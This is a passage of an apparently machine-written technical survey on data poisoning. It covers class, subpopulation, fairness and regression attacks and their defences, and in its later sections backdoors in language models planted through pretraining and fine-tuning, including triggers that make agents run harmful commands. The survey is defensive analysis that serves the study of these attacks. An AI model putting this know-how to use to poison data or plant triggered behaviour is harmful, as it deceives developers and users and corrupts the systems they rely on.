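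How far an attacker can shift a prediction with a given budget can depend greatly on the direction. Take the one-slope model with ten clean points at x = 1 and y = 1, and suppose the attacker can inject one point whose input and label lie between −3 and 3. The best point for lowering the prediction at x = 1 is (3, −3), which moves it from 1 to 0.05. The best point for raising it is (1.26, 3), which moves it only to 1.19, about a fifth as far. An assessor who tests only for the largest error will find the downward attack but won't learn how far an attacker could raise the prediction.

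### Sacrificing one class

Zhao and Lao (2022), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, consider attackers with two different aims. One wants the model to give almost every image the same label, for example making a military classifier report birds and planes as missiles. The other wants errors on a single class, so that the classifier overlooks missiles but labels everything else correctly. In both cases, the defender starts with a trained network and updates all its layers on new data that includes the attacker's images.

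The obvious method is to submit images with the wrong label. Zhao and Lao first alter the pixels to remove any resemblance to the label they are about to give. The network produces a score for each class, and the attacker minimises

c × (score for the false label) − (score for the true label)

where c balances the two terms. Their reasoning is that an image with no trace of the false class forces the network to move its boundary furthest. To confine the damage to one class, the attacker also submits images of the other classes with their correct labels, altered to look even more typical. These hold the other classes in place.

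In a test on CIFAR-10, trucks were the chosen class and half the training images were poisoned. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Poisoned images | Trucks | Worst-affected other class |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, all with wrong labels | 18.4 | 32.7 (deer) |
| Unaltered, only trucks with wrong labels | 8.0 | 2.7 (dogs) |
| Altered, only trucks with wrong labels | 51.1 | 5.3 (deer) |

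Accuracy on airplanes rose by 7.1 points under the third attack, probably because the attacker had labeled the trucks "airplane", which made the network predict that class more readily.

A poisoned share of 50% is far more than most outsiders could supply. On ImageNet, Zhao and Lao added 100 images to 1,000 clean ones (ε = 10%) and lowered accuracy on the chosen class by 62 points. Those 100 images should be compared with the 1,000 clean images in the update rather than the more than one million the network had already learned from. In their most dramatic result, a single crafted image cut ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 6.7%, but the network was updating on that image alone, with no clean data to counteract it.

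### Attacking a subpopulation

A group can be much smaller than a class, such as green cars or film reviews written in a certain style. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured target damage, which is the rise in error on new members of the group, and collateral damage, which is the rise in error on everything else. Their attacker can only add points and never sees the training set, but has a similar dataset from the same source. The attack has four steps:

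1. Train a private model on the similar data.
2. Use the features from its last layer to sort the examples into about 100 clusters.
3. Pick a cluster to attack.
4. Take real examples from that cluster, give them all the same wrong label, and submit them.

The attack needs no optimisation of the inputs. Collateral damage stays low if the cluster is distinct enough for the model to learn a separate rule for it. Clusters based on the last layer's features worked better than clusters based on raw pixels. Target damage in the five worst-hit clusters averaged 33 points with features and 19 with pixels.

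These are the results for large networks when the attacker injected about as many points as the group had in the training data. Each row averages the five worst-hit groups:

| Data | Injected points | ε | Target damage | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 181 | 0.7% | 61.6 points | 1.3 points |
| Faces, classified by gender | 38 | 0.5% | 38.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 136 | 1.1% | 12.9 points | 0.5 points |

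Doubling the number of injected reviews raised the damage to the review groups to 30.3 points, but doubling the number of photographs made almost no difference.

The averages describe an attacker who can choose among many groups after seeing which are weakest. An attacker who wants to harm one particular group may have much less success. Jagielski and colleagues also defined groups by recorded traits instead of clusters, and these groups were generally harder to attack. On census data, for example, accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when the attacker injected twice as many points as the group contained. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* reports that groups in the same census data still differ widely in how easy they are to attack when the attacker uses stronger methods that change both inputs and labels.

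Knowing the defender's type of network also made the attack more effective. When the attacker formed the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different type, target damage fell from about 62 points to 16.

Optimising the inputs helped the attack only when the defender trained just the last layer. On ten groups of faces, mislabeling alone did 8.4 points of damage. Influence functions raised that to 38.6 points but took about five hours per attack, while a faster gradient method reached 15.5 points in 40 seconds. When the defender trained the whole network, the gradient method did less damage than mislabeling alone, 18.2 points against 23.5.

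Grouping also makes it easier to attack several chosen inputs at once. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, gradient matching flipped 13.4% of 30 target images from one cluster, compared with 7.2% of 30 images picked at random from one class.

Jagielski and colleagues proved that some learners can't resist these attacks. Their argument resembles Kearns and Li's, but applies to a learner that labels each group using only the examples in that group. The attacker needs only as many points as the smallest group has members, which is at most n/k when n examples fall into k groups. The smallest successful attack therefore tends to need fewer points when the data contains more groups. Real networks share information between groups, and no group's accuracy fell to zero in the experiments. *Fragile Giants* (2024) continues this work, also using mislabeled points and clusters of the model's internal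 features.

### Widening the gap between protected groups

If the group is defined by race, gender or disability, the attacker may want to make a model discriminate, either to profit from its decisions or to discredit the organisation that uses it. The damage then depends on which measure of fairness the assessor uses:

- **The disparate impact ratio** divides the share of the disadvantaged group that gets the favorable outcome by the share of the advantaged group that does. US employment regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb for the lowest acceptable value.
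- **The demographic parity gap** is the difference between those two shares.
- **The equalised odds gap** compares error rates. It takes the difference between the groups among people whose true label is positive, then among those whose true label is negative, and keeps the larger.

Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The ratio of women's to men's approval rates is 0.9, and the demographic parity gap is 5 points. If an attack gets five more men approved and five more women refused, the ratio drops to 0.73 and the gap triples to 15 points. Only ten of 200 decisions have changed, so accuracy falls by at most 5 points, and by less if some of those ten were originally wrong.

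Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, used the gradient of the bilevel problem with a new objective. They maximised the loss on validation examples labeled as if every disadvantaged person should get the favorable outcome and every advantaged person should not. This pushes the model toward favoring the advantaged group and denying the disadvantaged one. They weighted the groups so that the larger one didn't dominate the loss.

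The attack was tested on COMPAS, records on 6,167 offenders in Florida, where the model predicts who will be arrested again within two years. The gap grew with the number of injected points, while accuracy fell less. Points crafted against a stand-in model also widened the gap, but their effect became erratic above a poisoned share of about 20%, and accuracy sometimes fell enough to reveal the attack. Points crafted against logistic regression also worked well on SVMs but had less effect on decision trees.

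Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, added a second term to the usual test loss:

(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) · d(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of test examples, zᵢ is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, z̄ is the average of z, and d is the model's score. The sum is large when one group's scores are systematically higher. A weight on this term lets the attacker choose how much accuracy to sacrifice for a wider gap between the groups.

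The second method, the anchoring attack, needs no gradients. In the lender example, the attacker adds men labelled "approved" who closely resemble refused men, and women labelled "refused" who closely resemble approved women. These points push the model towards approving the similar men and refusing the similar women. The attack was much faster than the gradient attack but widened the gap less.

In both studies, an attack designed to reduce accuracy had much less effect on fairness. A model that stays accurate in an ordinary poisoning test could therefore still be easy to bias.

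### How a fairness constraint can backfire

Developers sometimes require the gap between groups to stay below a limit during training. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) found that this requirement can make a model easier to poison. The weakest attacker in the paper only chooses which genuine examples enter the training set and can't change their labels. The paper's attacks concentrate on the smallest group and on its rarer label.

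For example, suppose 1,000 clean examples include 450 people with positive labels in the larger group but only 20 in the smaller one. The attacker adds 20 more positives from the smaller group, all genuine but so unusual that the model gets them wrong. Twenty mistakes in 1,020 examples can be tolerable for an ordinary model. But half of the smaller group's positives are now errors, so a model that must have equal error rates also has to misclassify 225 positives in the larger group, unless it learns to fit the unusual cases, which may cause errors elsewhere.

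The constraint applies to error rates, so one error in a group of 40 counts for more than ten errors in a group of 450. An attacker with an ε of only 2% can exploit this. The model may also become unfair in use. If such unusual cases are rare in new data, it will correctly classify nearly all of the smaller group's positives but only half of the larger group's, a gap of close to 50 points, compared with zero on the poisoned training data.

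Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, compared Chang and colleagues' attack with their own on COMPAS. They added 211 points to 2,111 clean ones (ε = 10%) and trained SVMs under a loose or a strict limit on the equalised odds gap. The limit applies to the training data, so the gap on test data can exceed it:

| Injected points | Accuracy, limit of 12 points | Gap | Accuracy, limit of 5 points | Gap |
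|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 10.8 points | 94.8% | 8.2 points |
| Random real examples | 93.6% | 10.1 points | 91.2% | 10.3 points |
| Chang and colleagues, chosen real examples | 83.0% | 5.1 points | 81.0% | 14.3 points |
| Van and colleagues, chosen real examples, aimed at the gap | 85.3% | 12.6 points | 80.2% | 18.5 points |
| Van and colleagues, one feature altered, aimed at the gap | 90.8% | 19.5 points | 89.7% | 20.7 points |

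Assessors need to look at both accuracy and the gap. Under the loose limit, Chang and colleagues' attack lowered the model's accuracy by 12 points but halved the gap, so an assessor who looked only at fairness would have seen an improvement. Tightening the limit worsened both accuracy and the gap. The last attack nearly doubled the gap under the loose limit and lowered accuracy by only about 4 points.

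A stricter limit doesn't always help the attacker. When Van and colleagues constrained the demographic parity gap instead, their attack with chosen real examples widened it by 2.0 points under the loose limit and by 0.4 under the strict one. The attack also lowered accuracy by less under the strict limit, 1.8 points instead of 3.4. But even without an attack, the strict limit lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 76.8%.

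The way the data was prepared probably makes these attacks look stronger than they would be in practice. Van and colleagues removed the 40% of examples that were hardest for an SVM from the clean and test data, then let the attacker choose from them. The clean data therefore contained few examples like the injected ones. The test set had only 528 people, so the error rates for the smallest subgroups are based on few cases.

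### Pushing a number up or down

Regression models predict a number, such as a price, a loan's interest rate or a dose. An influential 2018 paper by Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, *Manipulating Machine Learning*, attacked linear regression with two methods. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes both. An attacker with full knowledge follows the gradient of the bilevel problem. An attacker with less knowledge draws inputs that match the general statistics of the clean data, moves each feature to the end of its permitted range, then queries the model and gives the point a label at the opposite extreme from the prediction.

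Both methods raise the squared error, whether they push predictions too high or too low. To make predictions too high, the attacker would maximise the average prediction instead. Least squares doesn't limit how much a single point can change the fitted model, so the attack's effect depends heavily on the permitted range of inputs and labels.

Take a hypothetical clinic that predicts a daily dose from body weight. Its 100 clean records give a dose of 5 mg for a patient of average weight, plus 1 mg for every standard deviation above the average. The system accepts doses of up to 15 mg, and the attacker adds ten records with that dose (ε = 10%). The result depends on the weight the attacker gives these ten patients:

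| Weight in the ten added records | Dose for a light patient | Dose for an average patient | Dose for a heavy patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added records | 3 mg | 5 mg | 7 mg |
| Average | 3.91 mg | 5.91 mg | 7.91 mg |
| 3 standard deviations above average | 1.25 mg | 5.35 mg | 9.45 mg |

Light and heavy patients here are 2 standard deviations below and above the average weight. Injected records at the average weight raise everyone's dose by the same amount. Records at an extreme weight raise the dose for heavy patients much more, but they also lower it for light patients because the model's straight line tilts. Harming only one group of patients is therefore harder for an attacker with a linear model than with a neural network.

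### TRIM

The 2018 paper also introduced a defence, TRIM, which relies on injected points having large errors. It looks for the subset of the training data that a model can fit with the lowest loss, and trains only on that subset. To find it, TRIM fits a model, keeps the points with the smallest errors, and repeats until the subset stops changing. The defender has to decide in advance how many points to discard.

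TRIM would easily catch the ten average-weight records with a dose of 15 mg, because they lie 9 mg above the poisoned line. Less extreme doses are harder to detect, but the attacker then needs more records. Records at the average weight shift everyone's dose by λ times their distance from the normal dose, just as added values shift a mean. Ten records that are 10 mg too high raise the dose by 0.91 mg. If the attacker stays within 2 mg of the normal dose, the same shift takes 84 records.

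A larger number of moderate points can make TRIM worsen the attack. Suppose 760 clean doses are scattered around the correct line with a standard deviation of 1 mg, and the attacker adds 240 records that are each 2 mg too high (λ = 24%). The line rises by 0.48 mg, so the injected records now have an error of 1.52 mg. About 131 clean records have larger errors than that, most of them because their doses are low. A defender who knows that exactly 240 records were injected, and discards the 240 with the largest errors, removes these clean records and only 109 injected ones. The new line is 0.52 mg too high, and after a second round it is 0.58 mg too high.

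TRIM was also unreliable against subpopulation attacks. In Jagielski and colleagues' tests on faces, it reduced the damage to one group from 48 points to nothing, but another group lost 26 points with TRIM and 24 without it.

### Trading damage for stealth

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built this trade-off into the attacker's objective:

maximise α × (validation error) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection)

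The attacker considers only damage when α = 1 and mostly tries to avoid detection when α is near 0. To measure the risk of detection, the attacker draws one line a standard deviation above the clean model's predictions and another the same distance below, then multiplies the injected points' loss relative to one line by their loss relative to the other. The product is small for points near either line, which are far enough from the clean model's predictions to shift the model but no further than many clean points. The attacker also rescales the two parts of the objective, because otherwise one can outweigh the other.

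The tests used four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, house prices and energy use, with poisoned shares of up to 45%. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. Without a defence, stealthier points did less damage, as expected, but with a defence they could do more. TRIM and similar filters generally worked at low poisoned shares, in some cases only below about 15%. Against the stealthiest points, most defences left the model with a larger error than no defence. The results for small neural networks were similar or worse.

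Some defences must be told how much data to discard, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set these to 40%, however much was poisoned. When the poisoned share was small, most of the discarded points were clean, so this setting caused part of the harm. But a real defender wouldn't know the poisoned share either. The injected points also replaced clean ones instead of being added to them, which may slightly exaggerate the damage from injection alone.

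The paper's own defence, BayesClean, doesn't need an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of plausible values for each prediction, and discards points outside a band around the predicted value. Poisoned data that conflicts with the clean data makes the model less certain and widens the band, so BayesClean doesn't need to discard a fixed number of points. It was competitive with the other filters when little of the data was poisoned, and better than most when more than 20–30% was. An older method that relies on a small set of trusted examples also did well, except on house prices.

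The attacker in these tests wasn't specifically trying to evade BayesClean, so BayesClean's advantage may shrink once attackers know about it. In many settings, attackers also can't reach shares above 20%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that such shares are realistic for industrial sensors, because companies often buy many identical devices, and a flaw that lets an attacker into one lets them into all.

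### Promoting one product

A recommender system predicts how much each user will like each item and shows the items with the highest predictions. The attacker injects fake users, called profiles, each with a list of ratings. The attacker wants to change a product's predicted rating among real users, or the number of real users who see it in their top ten.

The number of fake profiles an attacker needs depends mainly on how many genuine ratings the product already has. If a shop ranks products by average rating and one product has 20 ratings that average 3 out of 5, the attacker needs 60 fake profiles that each give it five stars to raise the average to 4.5. A product with 2,000 ratings and the same average would need 6,000. In a shop with 100,000 users, 60 profiles are only 0.06% of the total, so expressing the attacker's budget as a share of all users would make the attack look negligible.

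Many recommenders use matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists. In 2016, Li, Wang, Singh and Vorobeychik extended gradient-based poisoning to these models. The attacker chooses all the ratings in a fake profile, because they determine which real users it resembles.

Suppose ten science-fiction fans and ten romance fans have each given a book 3 stars, and the model treats the two groups separately. Ten fake science-fiction fans who give the book 5 stars raise its predicted rating among real science-fiction fans to 4 and leave the romance fans' prediction at 3. Raising the overall average to 4 would take 20 fake profiles, so targeting one audience halves the number needed. However, each fake account must also rate enough science fiction to pass as a fan.

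Added profiles can also do good. Solans and colleagues describe work that injects "antidote" data into factorisation models to make their recommendations fairer.

### What 100 points buy

The same budget goes much further against some of these targets than others. Suppose the attacker can add 100 points to 10,000 clean ones, so ε = 1%:

| Aim | Likely effect of 100 points |
|---|---|
| Errors on a subpopulation of 100 | Error up by tens of points in the most vulnerable groups |
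| Errors on a class of 1,000 | Unknown, since Zhao and Lao's class-specific results used far larger shares |
| A wider gap between protected groups | Probably small, unless one group has very few examples with a given label |
| A higher dose for every patient | 0.1 mg if each injected dose is 10 mg too high, 0.02 mg if it is 2 mg too high |
| A better rating for a product with 20 ratings | Average up from 3 to 4.67 |

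The estimate for protected groups comes from Van and colleagues' smallest budget for injected data, ε = 2.5%. An attack aimed mostly at accuracy lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 88.2% but left the equalised odds gap at 8.6 points, the same as without an attack. They didn't test an attack aimed only at the gap at this budget.

When the target is a single input, a subpopulation or a product, an assessor should compare the number of points the attacker can inject with the number of clean examples that bear directly on that target. When the attacker wants to shift every prediction, the assessor should multiply the poisoned share of the whole dataset by how far an injected label can be from normal before someone notices.

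## Language models: a fixed number of documents or a share of the data

Large language models train on so much text that even a tiny share of it is a lot to write. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the data, attacking a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. A bigger training set would protect the model, because the attacker would have to write more. If the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, a bigger training set doesn't help, and it may make the attack easier by offering more places to insert them.

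In experiments, whether an attacker can plant a narrow behaviour seems to depend on the number of poisoned documents, while damage to the model's general quality depends on the poisoned share of the training data.

### 250 documents at every size

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of general text, a stage called pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual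 amount of text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. With three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models.

Souly and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They measured its effect with perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the output was noticeably worse.

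With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. With 250, it worked at every size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, which gives these shares:

- **600 million parameters:** 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%
- **13 billion parameters:** 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

The smallest model had the weakest backdoor, but it should have had the strongest if the share of poisoned data had decided the outcome. According to the charts Anthropic published with the study, 250 poisoned documents raised its perplexity by about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the other three models. With 500 documents, the increase at the end of training was between 355 and 460 for all four models.

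Larger models may learn more from each example, which could hide a real effect of dilution. The extra runs help rule that out because they changed the amount of clean text without changing the model. The 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether it trained on half the usual amount of clean text, the usual amount or double.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with 0.1% to 5% of the data poisoned. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and their share of the data had little effect. The attack needed more examples when more of them were packed into the same batches. The researchers suspect that the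 model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so putting many examples into one update wastes some of them.

### Fine-tuning

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the later and much shorter stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Raising the total number of training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. A formula they fitted to the results implies that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset and 34 in the larger one. They caution that other formulas could fit about as well.

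On GPT-3.5-turbo, the language-switching attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success in datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, affected this number more than the amount of clean data did. Lowering it to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

Most of the clean data added in the Llama experiment consisted of harmless instructions, which had little bearing on the attack. The number of harmful requests with refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data doesn't dilute the attack, but leaves open what would happen if the number of refusals grew a hundredfold.

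A fixed number of poisoned examples doesn't guarantee success either, because the same examples can work or fail depending on how the developer trains the model. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to answer in German after a trigger, using ten passes over 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples. With 16, 32 or 64 examples per update, all nine runs failed completely. With 256, two of three runs reached a 24% success rate and the third reached 2%. The clean examples were sequences of numbers, and replacing all of them with general instructions reduced success to zero, so the result may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning data.

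### What later clean training removes

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, but at very different speeds. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 updates, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly. The speed depended on how they had distributed the poisoned examples, but they tested too few arrangements to find a general rule. A backdoor learned entirely at the start of fine-tuning had almost disappeared after about 100,000 clean examples.

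Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions with English answers, and 100 of these brought the attack's success rate below 30%. With 2,000, Pythia's backdoor almost vanished. A real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against, but safety training might still remove a backdoor if it happened to cover that behaviour.

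The main experiment with 250 documents tested models right after pretraining, so it doesn't show that the gibberish backdoor would survive the further training a commercial model goes through before release.

### Harder behaviours need more

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. The attacker wanted an agent to run a harmful command whenever it met a trigger. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They also included that later training, using clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

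When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model and 13.1% for the smallest. A prompt counted as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. These results used an ordinary-looking trigger and the more effective of two ways of writing the documents. With the other way and the same budget, the attack succeeded on 3.2% of prompts for the largest model.

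Hu and colleagues tried smaller budgets only with a rarer trigger, which worked less well. In single runs of the largest model, the attack's success rate fell from 20.0% when 0.1% of the data was poisoned to 0.8% at 0.01%. It was 1.4% at 0.0005%, a slight rise the researchers attribute to noise. That smallest budget was still 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models, so 250 documents is not a general threshold for backdoors. Because every model trained on the same amount of text, these results don't show whether the number of documents required would grow with the dataset.

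It is also unclear how far the pattern extends to the leading commercial models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates that only 0.13% of attempts through web page comments succeed. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set.

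### General damage depends on the share

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's predictions on ordinary text worsen when its training data includes poisoned documents. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, using 8.7 billion to 39.9 billion tokens. The poisoned documents were chats in which gibberish or, in a second set of runs, French followed a trigger. They added these documents without removing any clean ones, then compared each poisoned model with a clean model trained on the same total number of tokens.

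The damage roughly followed a power law:

(perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × λᵃ

Both perplexities are for clean text, and λ is the poisoned share of tokens (Halder and colleagues call it ε). C sets the overall size of the damage, and the exponent a determines how quickly it shrinks as the share falls. To see why the exponent matters, suppose a share of 10% raises perplexity by 10%:

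| Exponent a | Rise at λ = 1% | Rise at λ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.32% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.001% |

The fitted exponents generally weren't whole numbers, and they changed during training. The exponent a started near 1, then fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. At the end of the planned training, both a and C were higher for larger models, so heavy poisoning harmed them more, but each reduction in the poisoned share also helped them more.

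The total amount of training text was fixed, so the poisoned models were trained on slightly less clean text than the clean ones, which accounts for some of the damage. Every poisoned document contained a trigger, so a model could learn to produce gibberish or French only for prompts with that trigger. Bad text without a trigger, such as Poison Fountain's faulty code, might do more general damage per token.

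### Why a simple model predicts damage proportional to the square

Halder and colleagues found the fractional exponents surprising because a smooth model that has finished training should have an exponent of 2. The one-slope model shows why. All its clean points are at x = 1 and y = 1, so the clean slope is 1. If a share λ of the data is at (1, −3) instead, the slope becomes

w = (1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−3) = 1 − 4λ

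The loss on the clean data is ½(w − 1)², which is 8λ². Raising the share λ from 1% to 10% raises the loss from 0.0008 to 0.08, a hundredfold increase.

The same reasoning applies to any model with smooth losses and a well-defined minimum. A small poisoned share λ moves the parameters by an amount proportional to λ. The clean model minimizes the clean loss, so the gradient there is zero and a small move raises the loss only in proportion to the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues proved that under these conditions the damage generally grows with λ², and that fractional exponents are impossible.

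### What breaks the square law

One way to break the square law is to stop training early. Suppose the one-slope model starts at 0 and covers only 90% of the distance to its final slope. The clean model then stops at 0.9, and the poisoned one at 0.9 × (1 − 4λ). The clean loss is still sloping there, and poisoning raises it by

0.36λ + 6.48λ²

At a share of 0.1%, the first term is about 55 times the second, so the damage is nearly proportional to λ, which explains an exponent of 1 but not a fractional one.

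Halder and colleagues explain fractional exponents by pointing to directions in which the loss is almost flat. A language model's loss rises steeply when its parameters move in some directions and hardly at all in others. The steep directions are learned quickly during training, and the flat ones take much longer. In a model with 168 million parameters, the researchers found signs that the flatness has a heavy tail, meaning that some directions are always much flatter than the rest. Some of these are still being learned however long training lasts.

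Longer training therefore has two opposing effects. The error left over from unlearned clean data shrinks with training time T as T⁻ᵝ, while the influence of the poison grows as Tᵞ, because even a weak pull eventually moves the parameters a long way in a flat direction. If training stops at about the time when the two effects balance, the exponent is

a = 2β / (β + γ)

With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, for example, a is 1.33. If there were no very flat directions, β would be extremely large and a would return to 2. This explanation is weakest on timing, because Halder and colleagues assume without showing that real training runs stop near the balance point.

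Fractional exponents provably occur in a simplified regression problem where rare examples have very large values and the learner limits their influence. The exponent depends on how much data there is for each parameter. If data is scarce, a poisoned example affects only a few parameters, but those have too little clean data to outweigh it. Lowering λ then reduces the number of parameters affected without reducing the damage to each. If data is plentiful, every parameter receives a small amount of poison, and the damage depends on the square of that amount. For one choice of tail distribution, the exponent is 0.5 with scarce data and 1 with plentiful data.

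Because of this dependence, Halder and colleagues warn that the law they measured may not hold for very small shares. They deliberately used larger shares than backdoor studies do, so their curves can't predict how a share of 0.00016% would affect general quality.

### The 2025 law for data quality

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, had already added data quality to the usual formula for predicting a language model's loss:

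loss = A/Nᵅ + B/(Dᵝ Qᵞ) + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Q is the share of samples that are clean, or 1 − λ. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments, and β and γ are unrelated to those in the formula for a. The researchers trained a small language model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. In up to half of the samples, they replaced half the tokens with random ones. In the best fit, β and γ were both about 0.40. For translation, where the corruption was milder, γ was only 0.17.

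When λ is small, the formula implies an extra loss of about γλB/Dᵝ, which is proportional to λ. That corresponds to an exponent of 1, close to what Halder and colleagues saw early in training. But Subramanyam and colleagues tested no corruption level below 10%, so their data can't distinguish an exponent of 1 from a slightly different one when the corrupted share is small.

Their fitted values also show that general damage shrinks sharply as the amount of clean data grows. Corrupting 10% of the samples raises perplexity by about 4.3% in a dataset of 100 million tokens and 0.7% in one of 10 billion. An attacker limited to 10 million tokens could still cause the 4.3% rise in the smaller dataset, but would raise perplexity by only about 0.006% in the larger one.

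### How both results can be true

A backdoor can escape this dilution because only clean points at the chosen input counteract it, which is also why one injected point was enough in the two-weight model of a targeted attack. A nonsense trigger phrase never appears in the clean text, so adding more clean text doesn't teach the model how to continue after it. If the trigger were instead a phrase that appeared once in every 100 million tokens, the clean data would contain 120 normal examples of it at 12 billion tokens and 2,600 at 260 billion, and the attacker would probably need more documents in the larger dataset. An attack on general quality is the extreme case, because it competes with all of the clean text.

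This explanation also fits the fine-tuning results, where harmless instructions hardly weakened the attack but a hundred English answers to German questions weakened it greatly. It doesn't explain why attacking a language model takes 250 documents instead of one. This is probably partly because pretraining makes only a small update for each document and may partly undo it later.

### Attacks without a trigger

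Attacks that teach a model false claims or change its preferences are a useful test of whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a share of the data, because no trigger separates the poisoned documents from clean ones. A fixed number should still work if clean text rarely discusses the subject, but the number required should grow with the dataset if clean text discusses it often.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* describes an experiment on language models' preferences between rival companies, such as Citroën over Renault and Boeing over Airbus. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poisoned text repeated 40 short passages favouring one company. Even the smallest share tested, 0.001% of tokens, shifted every pretrained model toward that company. The proportion of test questions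 on which the model preferred the company rose by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest.

The larger model had also seen about 20 times as many poisoned tokens, since its training set was 20 times as big. Comparing models that saw similar numbers of poisoned tokens removes most of the difference:

| Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Parameters | Poisoned share | Shift in preference |
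|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

In each pair, the poisoned share differs tenfold but the shift is similar. The amount of poisoned text therefore predicts the effect much better than the share does, even without a trigger. The models also differ in size, which could affect the comparison, but the result is what one would expect if few web pages directly compare these companies.

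Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers trained the models on clean instructions. At a share of 0.1%, the largest model's shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, while the smallest model's fell from 18.6 to 7.4. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with larger models more likely to keep the attacker's behaviour. A preference without a trigger may be easier to remove because ordinary questions and answers can contradict it, whereas clean training rarely affects a behaviour that depends on a trigger.

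Zhang and colleagues studied preferences of this kind in 2024, along with several backdoors. According to Souly and colleagues, that work showed that an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data could plant behaviours for several malicious purposes. But all the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data.

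Medical misinformation is a harder test, since the web contains a lot of correct medical text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which false medical claims made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. A share that small can matter, but the result doesn't show whether the same number of false articles would work in a larger dataset. To find out, researchers would have to keep the number of false articles fixed while adding more correct text about the same treatments. If the effect shrank, a larger medical dataset would offer some protection against false claims, though little against a nonsense trigger.

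## How filtering, robust training and partitioning limit an attacker

A defence can reduce the damage an attacker does with a given number of injected points by restricting which points the attacker can use, or by limiting how far each one can move the model. Filters, which discard suspicious points before training, need the least computation. They work well against attackers who ignore them, but are much less effective when an attacker plans for them.

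### Filters that look for unusual points

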